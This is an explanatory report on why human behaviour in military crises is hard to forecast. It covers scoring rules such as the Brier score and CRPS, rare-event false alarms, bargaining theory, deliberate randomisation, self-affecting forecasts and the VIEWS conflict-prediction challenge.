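# Forecasting Human Behaviour in Crises: The Limits of Algorithms in Military Decisions

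## What a military forecast is and how it is scored

A military forecast is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for a possible future event in a conflict. It may concern where a missile will land, whether fighting will break out in a border province before the end of the year, or whether a government will retaliate for an attack. Military staffs have long made such estimates, and many now use software to make them.

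Once radar has measured a ballistic missile's position and speed, a computer can work out roughly where it will come down, because gravity and air resistance fix most of its remaining path. Whether the government under attack will strike back is harder to forecast, because it depends on what its leaders want, what they believe about the attacker and what they expect the attacker to do next. Nobody can measure those things directly, and both governments have reasons to hide them. Such forecasts are hardest in a crisis, meaning a confrontation in which leaders see a high risk of war or escalation and have little time to decide.

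Most of this software is decision support, which gives people analysis, predictions or recommendations but does not use force. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguishes it from automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets on their own. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top tier of American military headquarters, held licences for one such product, the Maven Smart System, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Much of what these systems do, such as pulling reports into a common store, building displays and sending out formatted orders, is not forecasting. They forecast when they estimate which friendly units will run out of ammunition, or how much risk an adversary's unusual behaviour signals. A planner can check the ammunition estimate against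 stocks and rates of fire, but the risk estimate is a guess about the adversary's intentions.

### Physical and human prediction

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises commanders to examine a system's scope, its data and how people will work with it. Central to this advice is the difference between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about human interactions, for which "we lack accurate models and directly observed data". The report notes that combat is rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and that sensor locations and deliberate deception skew those examples. It also covers users' failings, including automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or do nothing when it gives none, despite other available evidence.

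*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, explains the reasoning in more detail by comparing human decisions with the weather. Meteorologists have long observed the weather with good instruments and understand its physics reasonably well, yet their forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead. Human decisions are more complex, less understood and only partly observable. The paper therefore recommends extra scrutiny for any system that makes predictions, unless those predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as with a missile's impact point. It also cites research showing that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated.

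The behaviour of large numbers of people can be more predictable than the missile example suggests. Probasco and colleagues mention models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until 2020, when the pandemic changed everyone's habits at once. The models worked while conditions resembled their training data and failed when conditions shifted, and a crisis is almost by definition such a shift. Unlike most shoppers, the people being forecast in a crisis may also be trying to defeat the forecast.

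Military decisions also differ by level of war, and the higher levels offer fewer comparable cases. Officers speak of three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, including which target to hit or which ridge to hold. The operational level covers campaigns, in which a commander combines many engagements across a region. One example is the planning cycle for American air operations, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe as needing 72 hours of lead time. CSET wrote its framework for commanders at this level. At the strategic level, governments decide whether to fight, for what and when to stop. Human choices matter at all three levels, but an army may fight hundreds of artillery duels in a month, while its government may face one decision about going to war in a generation.

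### Three targets of a forecast

Discussions of conflict forecasting often run together three different questions, and success with one is weak evidence of success with another.

One kind of military forecast is about where violence is likely over the coming months. A modeller might estimate the number of deaths in each country, or the chance of any deaths in each province. Statistical methods are best suited to this kind of forecast because there are thousands of past months to learn from and wars tend to continue.

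Another is whether a particular event will happen by a deadline, such as whether two named states will exchange fire across their border before 1 March. The answer is yes or no. A sensible forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable cases, and then adjusts for what is special about this one. For war between states the base rate is very low. Uppsala University's *UCDP* recorded eight interstate conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its series began in 1946. Some 190 states make about 18,000 possible pairs, so even in the record year well under one pair in a thousand was fighting. Base rates can also change. An analyst who relied on 2023 alone would have underestimated the number of conflicts in 2025 by a factor of four.

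The hardest thing to forecast is what a particular leader will decide, such as whether a president will order a second strike tonight or accept terms. Few past cases are comparable, and it is often unclear which ones are. The leader may choose an option that no forecaster listed, or may not have decided yet. A model that ranks provinces by danger very well may still be no help in predicting such a decision.

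### The records behind the forecasts

Scoring a forecast requires a record of what happened. For armed conflict, two collections provide most of the records used, and they count different things.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts deaths from organised violence in an event dataset that covers the world from 1989 to the end of 2025. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result, at a specific place and date. Full-time staff code the events by hand, starting from a monthly search of world news for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre". They give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. UCDP reviews the data before each yearly release, and publishes provisional "candidate" events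 every month for users who need data sooner.

UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, that causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. If a border clash kills 20 soldiers in late December and 20 more in early January, and the fighting then stops, neither year meets the threshold, even though 40 soldiers died.

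The other collection, Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), includes a wider range of events and sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle. Its researchers sort events into six types and 25 sub-types, including air strikes, peaceful protests, arrests and peace agreements. They use sources in over 75 languages and publish every week. When reports of deaths conflict, they record the most conservative figure, and when there is no information, they enter zero.

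ACLED therefore records a firefight in which nobody dies as a battle, while UCDP does not record it, so a forecast of "fighting on the border in March" could be right by one dataset and wrong by the other. Both datasets depend on what was reported. Högbladh warns that news coverage varies greatly between periods and regions, partly because agencies open and close offices, and she describes UCDP's dataset as a tool for comparison rather than the fullest picture of any one conflict. A model trained on such data may partly learn where the journalists were. Neither dataset records orders that a leader considered but never gave, which may be the most interesting cases for a student of crises.

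### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The version now common for yes-or-no questions takes the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages the result over all questions:

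Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for both answers, "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those given here. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version each one uses.

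The score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. Overconfidence and excessive hedging therefore both worsen the score on average.

The second term, p(1 − p), remains however good the forecaster is. Probasco and colleagues make the same point with a fair coin. A thousand flips will establish that heads comes up half the time but won't help predict the next flip. The coin's expected Brier score therefore has a floor of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They use the example to challenge a Russian statement that raises the prospect of AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", and they suggest that a question like "Where will the enemies move?" also has a floor. Nobody knows the floor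 for an enemy's next move, so a poor score may mean that the model is poor or that no model could do much better.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found the forecasters overconfident, because it rained only half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration is not enough, though, since someone who forecasts the long-run average every day will be well calibrated but never tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, provided they turn out to be right.

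A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as "next month will be like this month" that a model must beat to be useful. *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, Wilson's training course for meteorologists, distinguishes accuracy, which the Brier score measures, from skill, which the Brier skill score measures. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, so zero means no improvement over the baseline and 1 means perfect forecasts. In Brier's example, ten forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasts therefore had a skill of about 55%, but the sample is far too small to prove anything.

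In conflict data the baseline is often hard to beat, because most places change little from one month to the next. It fails when things change suddenly. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reported that UCDP registered around 76,500 deaths in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups. This was an increase of more than 400% in a year, so a forecast that repeated the 2024 figure would have been too low by more than 60,000 deaths. Commanders and governments want warning of such sudden changes, but a forecast can score well on average and still miss them.

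### Rare events and false alarms

Low base rates also mean that most alarms can be false even when the alarm's error rates are low, which catches out even people who work with statistics. Suppose that conflict breaks out in 10 of 1,000 country-months, each being one country watched for one month. An alarm that catches 90% of the outbreaks and wrongly sounds in 5% of the quiet months would give 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

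| | Outbreak | Quiet month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 or so alarms, 9 are right, or about 15%. There are so many quiet months that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the 1,000 months had 100 outbreaks, two in three alarms from the same system would be right, but with a single outbreak, fewer than one in fifty would be. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim that a system "detects 90% of attacks" without knowing the false-alarm rate and how common attacks are.

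The Brier score can mislead here as well. A forecaster who says "1%" for every one of the 1,000 months scores 0.0099, which looks excellent but reflects no foresight. If analysts treat each alarm as certain war and each silence as certain peace, the alarm scores about 0.05, about five times as high. If they correctly read the same alarm as a probability of war, 15% when it sounds and about 0.1% when it does not, the score falls to about 0.0086, a skill of 13% over the baseline.

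### From forecast to action

An alarm that is wrong 85% of the time may still be well worth having, because it raises the estimated risk from 1% to 15%. A precaution is worth taking when its drawbacks are smaller than the probability multiplied by the loss it would avert. A 15% risk may justify recalling diplomats' families, but bombing the neighbour's airfields at that level of risk would usually start a war that was not coming.

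Four steps therefore need separate names. The forecast is the stated probability. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth, which risks are acceptable and what to do given the forecast. A directive is the aim, limits and conditions that a person gives a subordinate or machine, and the action is what the subordinate or machine then does. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses a similar scheme to argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

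Suppose the software gives a border district a 15% chance of fighting this month. The commander judges that extra patrols are justified but that moving artillery forward is not, because the other side might take it for preparation to attack. The commander directs the patrols to go as far as the river but not cross it, and to fire only if fired upon. The patrols go out, and no fighting occurs that month. The patrols may have deterred an attack, or there may never have been one coming, but the dataset will show a false alarm either way.

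## Theoretical reasons why crisis behaviour is hard to predict

The commander in that border district never learned whether the patrols had stopped an attack, because only the other side knew whether it had planned one. Much of the theory about predicting crises starts with this kind of secret. The rest concerns chance, deliberate randomness and how a forecast affects the people it describes. Better data or stronger models would reduce some of these obstacles, but others would remain even if both were perfect.

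### Hidden information

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province they could divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B prefers giving A any share below p + cB to war. As long as war costs something, there are divisions between these two figures, and all of them leave both sides better off than war.

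Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If B offers 0.55, A should accept.

Now suppose A has a secret weapon and privately knows that its chance of winning is 0.8. War is then worth 0.7 to A, so A rejects the offer of 0.55 and fights. Both sides would prefer a deal giving A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war, but B does not offer one because it doesn't know about the weapon and the facts it has suggest that A's chance is 0.6. An outside analyst, or a computer given every public document, would have those same facts and would also predict that A accepts the offer.

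A cannot convince B of its strength just by stating it. If claiming a 0.8 chance of winning earned a better offer, A would claim it whatever its real chance was, so B has no reason to believe it. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

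B may even risk war knowingly. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is the strong type, with a 0.8 chance of winning, and a 70% chance that A is the weak type, with a 0.6 chance. An offer of 0.75 would satisfy either type and leave B with 0.25 for certain. An offer of 0.55 gives B 0.45 if A is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.1 to B if A is strong. The low offer gives B 0.345 on average, so B does better with it despite the 30% chance of war. A forecaster who knows exactly what B knows can do no better than forecast a 30% chance of war, so the expected Brier score cannot fall below 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

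*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) builds a general argument about prediction on Fearon's model. The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's known variables leave unexplained. Facts that both sides know, such as the size of an army, affect the terms of a deal but give neither side a reason to fight. War therefore depends on what at least one side misjudged, and a side that could have foreseen its mistake would have changed its offer. Analysts can rule out the many pairs of states that have no quarrel or no means to fight, and they may even foresee crises. But Gartzke concluded that predicting which crises turn into wars would be about as hard as predicting a coin toss.

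*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) acknowledged that the coin toss came from a mistake in the proof. In its example, A and B dispute $100 and have even odds of winning a war. War costs A $20 and costs B between $0 and $C, with every amount equally likely. A makes a demand, which B either accepts or fights over. Gartzke had A demand the most that a B with average war costs would accept, so half of all possible Bs would fight. But A also pays for a war, so it should demand less. The corrected chance of war is 1/2 − 10/C, which is 30% when C is 50, 10% when C is 25, and zero when C is 20.

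The correction helps forecasters in one respect, because someone who could estimate both sides' war costs could tell a crisis with a 10% chance of war from one with a 30% chance. That distinction is valuable even though neither probability determines what will happen. Coletta and Gartzke doubt that researchers can measure those costs well enough to test the theory. They add that A's costs and the spread of B's may vary together, which would make the comparison less clear.

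Gartzke accepts that an observer with access to the competing states' secrets might predict wars. A spy on A's general staff, for example, could report the 0.8. States also show that they are not bluffing by taking steps that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation in public, although Fearon points out that such signals often work by creating a real risk of war. Intelligence is less useful for forecasting when the parties can act on it. If the spy works for B, B raises its offer to 0.75 and no war occurs. When the parties themselves have better intelligence, wars become rarer, but those that still happen are the ones that the intelligence missed.

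Forecasting errors average out over many crises, but not in a single one. If 100 independent crises each carry a 30% risk of war, about 30 will end in war, and the total will usually fall between 21 and 39. A relief agency can plan its budget on that figure, but a president facing one crisis cannot use it to determine whether that crisis will end in war.

The theory also assumes rational leaders, and irrational ones may be easier to predict. Gartzke cites Fearon's earlier remark that academics can predict better than leaders only if those leaders have significant cognitive biases. There is reason to think they do. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) describes a long record of belligerents who overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated their losses. A model can learn such a bias if it is consistent.

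Wars can also start without hidden information. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem: a declining state may attack now because its rising rival cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later. Powell (2006) suggests that commitment problems may help overcome the limitations of explanations based on hidden information. Gartzke thinks wars of this type are rare, because both sides can see that they would be long and ruinous. When such a war does threaten, analysts may be able to see the danger building for years in public data on armies and economies, but they could not use those data to predict the month in which a state will act.

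### Deliberate unpredictability

An opponent may also have good reason to behave at random. For example, an attacker might be able to approach a town by two equally good roads when the defender can guard only one, so that an attack succeeds only on the unguarded road. If the attacker takes the north road 60% of the time, a defender who notices will always guard that road and hold the attacker's success rate to 40%. The attacker can avoid giving the defender a pattern to exploit only by choosing between the roads at random with equal probability. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Schelling (1980, first published 1960) explains it in *The Strategy of Conflict* as protection against "tell-tale regularities of behavior" that an adversary might discern.

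The best mix can be uneven. For example, one road might be so poor that an attack along it succeeds only half the time even when nobody guards it.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Defender guards good road | Defender guards poor road |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by good road | 0% | 100% |
| Attack by poor road | 50% | 0% |

Let x be the chance that the attacker takes the good road. The attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − x) if the defender guards the good road, and with probability x if the defender guards the poor one. The defender cannot exploit the attacker's strategy when these probabilities are equal, at x = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the defender guards the good road two times in three. A careful attacker therefore takes the poor road two times in three, and a forecaster who studied only the map would usually predict the wrong road.

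*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) discusses a similar problem with surprise attacks. According to Handel's paradox, a very risky attack seems so unlikely that it becomes less risky. Brenner gives the example of high-ranking American officers who refused in 1941 to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable.

If the opponent in the two-road game randomises its choice in the right proportions, the best forecast is a two-thirds chance of the poor road, with an expected Brier score of about 0.22. As with the coin, a longer record would not improve the next forecast. A stronger model helps only if the opponent's choices still contain a pattern, and the opponent can use its own models to find and remove that pattern. Brenner expects AI to intensify this competition between governments rather than end surprise.

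Real armies cannot randomise freely, though. They need fuel, bridges and rehearsed plans, all of which leave traces. More importantly, a crisis is rarely a pure contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because both usually want to avoid a catastrophic war. Schelling argues that in such situations a government often wants its opponent to predict its behaviour correctly. The United States stationed troops in Europe as a "trip wire" so that Soviet leaders would expect an attack there to bring America into the war. Alliances, published doctrine and obvious interests make some responses regular for the same reason. A government may also make clear to the enemy what limits it will observe in a war, while varying its air sorties at random within those limits. An analyst might then forecast quite reliably whether that state would defend an ally, but not when its aircraft would take off.

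Schelling also argued that chance can make a nuclear threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor provocation is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. In what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", a government instead takes steps, such as putting forces on alert or entering a limited war, that make a larger war more likely through false alarm, panic or misunderstanding. The government then no longer fully controls whether the larger war happens.

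A small risk of war can be enough to deter an opponent. Suppose the opponent would gain 1 by going ahead and lose 19 in a general war. If the chance of war is r, going ahead is worth (1 − r) − 19r = 1 − 20r on average, which is negative whenever r exceeds 1 in 20. A 6% risk of war would therefore deter this opponent, and threatening that risk is more believable than threatening certain war.

A spy cannot report the outcome of such a crisis in advance, because nobody has decided it. A forecaster can still track the risk to some extent. Schelling observes that a government cannot raise the danger just by announcing that it was 2% yesterday and is 7% today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control. Outsiders can see many such moves, but they cannot easily tell whether a given move raised the risk to 2% or to 7%.

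### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments react to one another's moves and can also react to forecasts, whereas rain, as Brenner remarks, does not stop because someone carries an umbrella. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described.

Machine-learning researchers normally judge a model by its risk, which is its average loss over a fixed population of cases. The loss could be the squared gap in the Brier score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a line of research that lets the model affect the cases. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. The performative risk is then

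PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

or the expected loss under the data that the deployed model itself induces. A model can reduce this loss in two ways. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to forecast.

A forecast of an attack can change whether the attack happens. If a government publishes a warning that its neighbour will probably attack within a week, the neighbour may lose the advantage of surprise, see reinforcements arrive and call off the attack. A leaked warning can also provoke an attack. A neighbour that had no plan to attack may learn that the other side expects one, conclude that the other side will strike first, and decide to strike before it does. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply the danger in this way even between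 two rational players. The Soviet programme RYAN, which monitored signs of a Western nuclear strike in the 1980s, raised the same worry in practice.

To see how this affects scoring, suppose the chance of war is 10% if the published forecast is zero, and each percentage point in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.8 points.

| Published chance of war | Real chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
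|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the worst score in the table and makes war five times as likely as a forecast of zero does. A forecast of 100% scores as well as a forecast of zero because it largely brings about the war it predicts. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. Here it does, so a developer who tuned a warning system only for accuracy could end up with one that provokes wars.

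Regular retraining would not fix this. If the system first publishes a forecast of 10%, the real chance becomes 18%. After retraining, it publishes 18% and the real chance rises to about 24%. Further updates move both figures towards 50%, and each update looks justified by the latest data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the stable point where such a process ends to an echo chamber, because the model's forecasts then match the data.

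The best-known reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose that warnings deter attackers, so that the chance of attack is 60% minus half the figure the government publishes. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because publishing it lowers the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would be right because the chance then falls to exactly 40%.

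In a crisis, publishing a forecast may change the other side's behaviour so that the forecast is no longer accurate. If a state cancels its attack whenever the published chance of attack is above 50% and otherwise goes ahead, no published figure can match the result. Even when some figure would stay accurate after publication, the forecaster needs to know how the other side will respond in order to find it, and few past cases would show this. Secrecy avoids the problem only until a commander acts on the forecast, for example by moving troops, because the other side can see the movement and respond to it.

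How often this happens in real conflicts is unclear. United Nations University's *Governing the Invisible* (2026), an opinion article by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns of "endogenous risk loops" in which defence models or trading algorithms add to the instability they measure. It documents no case of such a loop causing a conflict.

### Few cases, new conditions and false data

Statistical models need many examples, and there have been few nuclear crises. If historians agreed on a list of 30, none of which ended in nuclear war, that record would be compatible with a one-in-a-million risk of war per crisis, but also with a 5% risk. At 5%, the chance of avoiding war in all 30 would be about 21%. Schelling compares a government that takes comfort from surviving one such crisis to a person who survives one turn of Russian roulette and decides that it isn't dangerous.

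Extreme outcomes make averages unreliable too. If 99 wars kill 1,000 people each and the hundredth kills 10 million, the average is about 101,000 deaths. A modeller whose data stopped at the ninety-ninth war would have estimated an average of 1,000.

Forecasters can enlarge the sample by adding lesser confrontations, which are much more common, but they must then assume that evidence from border skirmishes applies to nuclear standoffs. They can also generate synthetic data, artificial cases with the statistical properties of real ones. Brenner objects that synthetic data imitates the historical record and so has the same gaps.

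Precedent can be misleading even when the historical record is long. In 1962 the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles on the island, since it had never done anything similar before. Brenner argues that a system trained only on historical data would be inclined to make the same error. That is plausible, but people also rely too heavily on precedent, as did these analysts and the officers who dismissed the possibility of an attack on Pearl Harbor. Today's language models can make this error too, but they can also read new reports and reason about why a government might break with its habits.

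Renic believes that wars differ too much for comparisons between them to be useful. He notes that success for Ukraine could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single probability of "success", but less of a problem for a forecaster who asks about each outcome separately, such as whether Ukraine will control Crimea on a given date. Forecasts cannot settle which of these outcomes would justify a war, because that is a matter of judgement.

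His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that tables of tanks, money and terrain leave out will, cohesion and luck. In February 2022, many experts in Russia and the West wrongly predicted that Russian forces would quickly overwhelm Ukraine. Models could perhaps estimate will indirectly, from desertion rates or volunteer numbers, but the most revealing figures often appear only after the fighting has started.

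Adversaries also corrupt the data on purpose. If an army holds an exercise near the border every month for a year and then withdraws each time, both analysts and models may come to treat massed tanks as harmless and miss an invasion that starts the same way. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the error. AI has also made forged images and documents easier to produce, as Brenner warns. However, deception takes effort, and it is harder to plant false evidence in satellite images, intercepted messages and agents' reports all at once than in only one of them. A system that compares independent sources could catch some fakes that a busy analyst would miss.

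### Friction and interaction

A forecaster could correctly predict what leaders will order and still be wrong about what happens, because the order may not be carried out as intended. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the reason friction: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and even the least important individual in an army can cause a delay. In a later chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he grouped these mishaps with danger, physical effort and the problems of information under the term "general friction".

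Clausewitz argued that war is also unpredictable because the enemy reacts. He wrote that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable", in a passage quoted in Beyerchen's *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). Clausewitz compared war to wrestling, in which each man's position depends on pressure from the other. Studying each wrestler separately would not show what positions they would end up in.

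Beyerchen, a historian, connects this with nonlinear systems, in which effects can be disproportionate to their causes. One of his examples is a pendulum swinging over three magnets. It obeys known laws, but a tiny difference in where it starts can send it along a different path. Better measurement extends forecasts only modestly in such a system. If errors double every day, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days to the useful forecast.

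The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Beyerchen also discusses, distinguished chance events whose effects average out from those whose effects grow. Most friction in war may average out. Staff officers who have timed many marches can allow for rain without knowing when it will fall, and Clausewitz thought that a good general learns from experience how much precision to expect. Friction becomes dangerous when a single lost message or mistaken shot sets off a chain of retaliation. A model could estimate how often messages get lost, but not which lost message will have this effect.

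Beyerchen bases his argument on a close reading of Clausewitz and comparisons with physics. He did not measure how fast errors grow in actual wars, so he gives no figure for how far ahead a crisis can be forecast. Even with the pendulum, an observer can anticipate the general kind of pattern of motion.

### Removable and permanent limits

Some of these obstacles would disappear for an analyst with unlimited computing power and access to every file held by both governments. That analyst would know A's true chance of winning and would see the orders for a fake exercise. Other obstacles would remain, because the files would not contain decisions that leaders had yet to make or false alarms that had yet to occur.

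| Obstacle | Could more data or stronger models remove it? |
|---|---|
| Overlooked patterns in available reports | Largely |
| Secret strength or resolve | Partly, while intelligence stays ahead of concealment |
| Missing or faked data | Partly, by comparing independent sources |
| Routine friction | Its average effect, but not the single mishap |
| Reactions to the forecast | Partly, if the forecaster can learn how people respond |
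| Scarcity of nuclear crises | No, because only more crises would add real cases |
| True randomisation and accidents | No |
| Choices that leaders have not yet made | No |

The obstacles marked "partly" depend on what the opponent does. An army that discovers how its plans leaked will change its codes, and one that knows the enemy is counting its trucks for a model will move them at night. Progress on these obstacles is possible but may not last, because a system that performed well in one crisis may lose its best source of data before the next.

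Forecasting can still be useful despite a permanent limit on its accuracy. In the bargaining example, nobody outside A's government could do better than 30%, but that is hundreds of times the yearly base rate for a pair of states. Only measuring the accuracy of conflict models can show how close existing methods come to the limit, and a model that keeps improving as its developers add data has evidently not reached it.

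Crisis behaviour also becomes easier to predict as the event approaches. On Monday no one can be sure what a leader will decide on Friday, perhaps not even the leader. Once the leader gives the order on Friday night, the decision exists and can be discovered. An intelligence service that intercepts the order can give near-certain warning of an attack on Saturday morning, but the government receiving the warning has only a few hours to act on it.

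## Statistical forecasts of armed conflict tested against events

Since 2020, researchers have tested conflict models in public contests that require every entrant to forecast future months. The organisers run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University that publishes free forecasts of conflict deaths. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users, although they rarely tell the VIEWS team what they do with the forecasts. The contests measure how much a statistical model improves on the simple rule that violence continues where it is already happening, and so far the best models have improved on it only slightly.

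### How a conflict model is built

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe one model from start to finish in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. They work at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, in a centre funded by the German defence and foreign ministries. Their map divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 square cells, each about 55 kilometres across near the equator. For each cell and month since 1990, a table gives UCDP's count of deaths in state-based conflict. The table also covers geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and, to some extent, the economy. In an average month, only about 50 cells have any deaths.

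The team trains a separate model for each lead time from 3 to 14 months. The 14-month model compares conditions in a cell in one month with deaths in the same cell 14 months later, and looks for patterns that hold across millions of such pairs. Forecasts for 2018 use data up to October 2017, so the last pair available for this model starts in August 2016.

Each model has two stages, both built from many decision trees, which together usually forecast better than a single tree. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in the cell last month, until each group contains cases with similar outcomes. The first stage estimates the chance that anyone will die in the cell. The second stage is trained only on months with deaths, and estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The program then generates 1,000 possible death tolls for each cell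 and month. If the first stage gives a 20% chance of any deaths, 200 of these tolls come from the second stage and 800 are zeros.

A forecast that gives the probability of each possible death toll is more useful than a single figure. A forecast of 1.2 deaths on average could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and a government would prepare for these very differently.

Finally, the team tests the model on months kept out of the training data. It forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to the previous October. Such tests can still overstate a model's accuracy, because its developers know what happened in those years and may keep adjusting the model until the results look good. The preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team in the latest VIEWS contest chose how many past months to use for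 each country by minimising its error on the test set. Teams cannot tune their models to the outcomes in this way when they submit forecasts before the events.

### The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge

VIEWS invited entries in April 2023, with funding from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. Their final forecasts, delivered in late June 2024, used data up to April 2024 and covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Because a single year is a small sample, teams also forecast the years 2018 to 2023 as a test. Nine teams forecast deaths by country for the whole world, and six forecast them by grid cell for Africa and the Middle East; two teams did both. The methods ranged from simple tallies of past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

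Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, explain the scoring. The main measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to numbers. For every possible toll x, it takes the forecast probability of x or fewer deaths, compares that with what happened (1 if the real toll was x or lower, 0 if it was higher), squares the gap and adds up the results:

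CRPS = sum over all x of (forecast probability of x or fewer deaths − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The article compares a confident forecast with a more cautious one:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

In the data, 87% of country-months have no deaths. With that mix of outcomes, the confident forecast would have a much better average than the cautious one, at about 11.5. If the two outcomes were equally common, the cautious forecast would have the better average, 30 against about 41. A score averaged over mostly peaceful months therefore favours models that rarely predict deaths.

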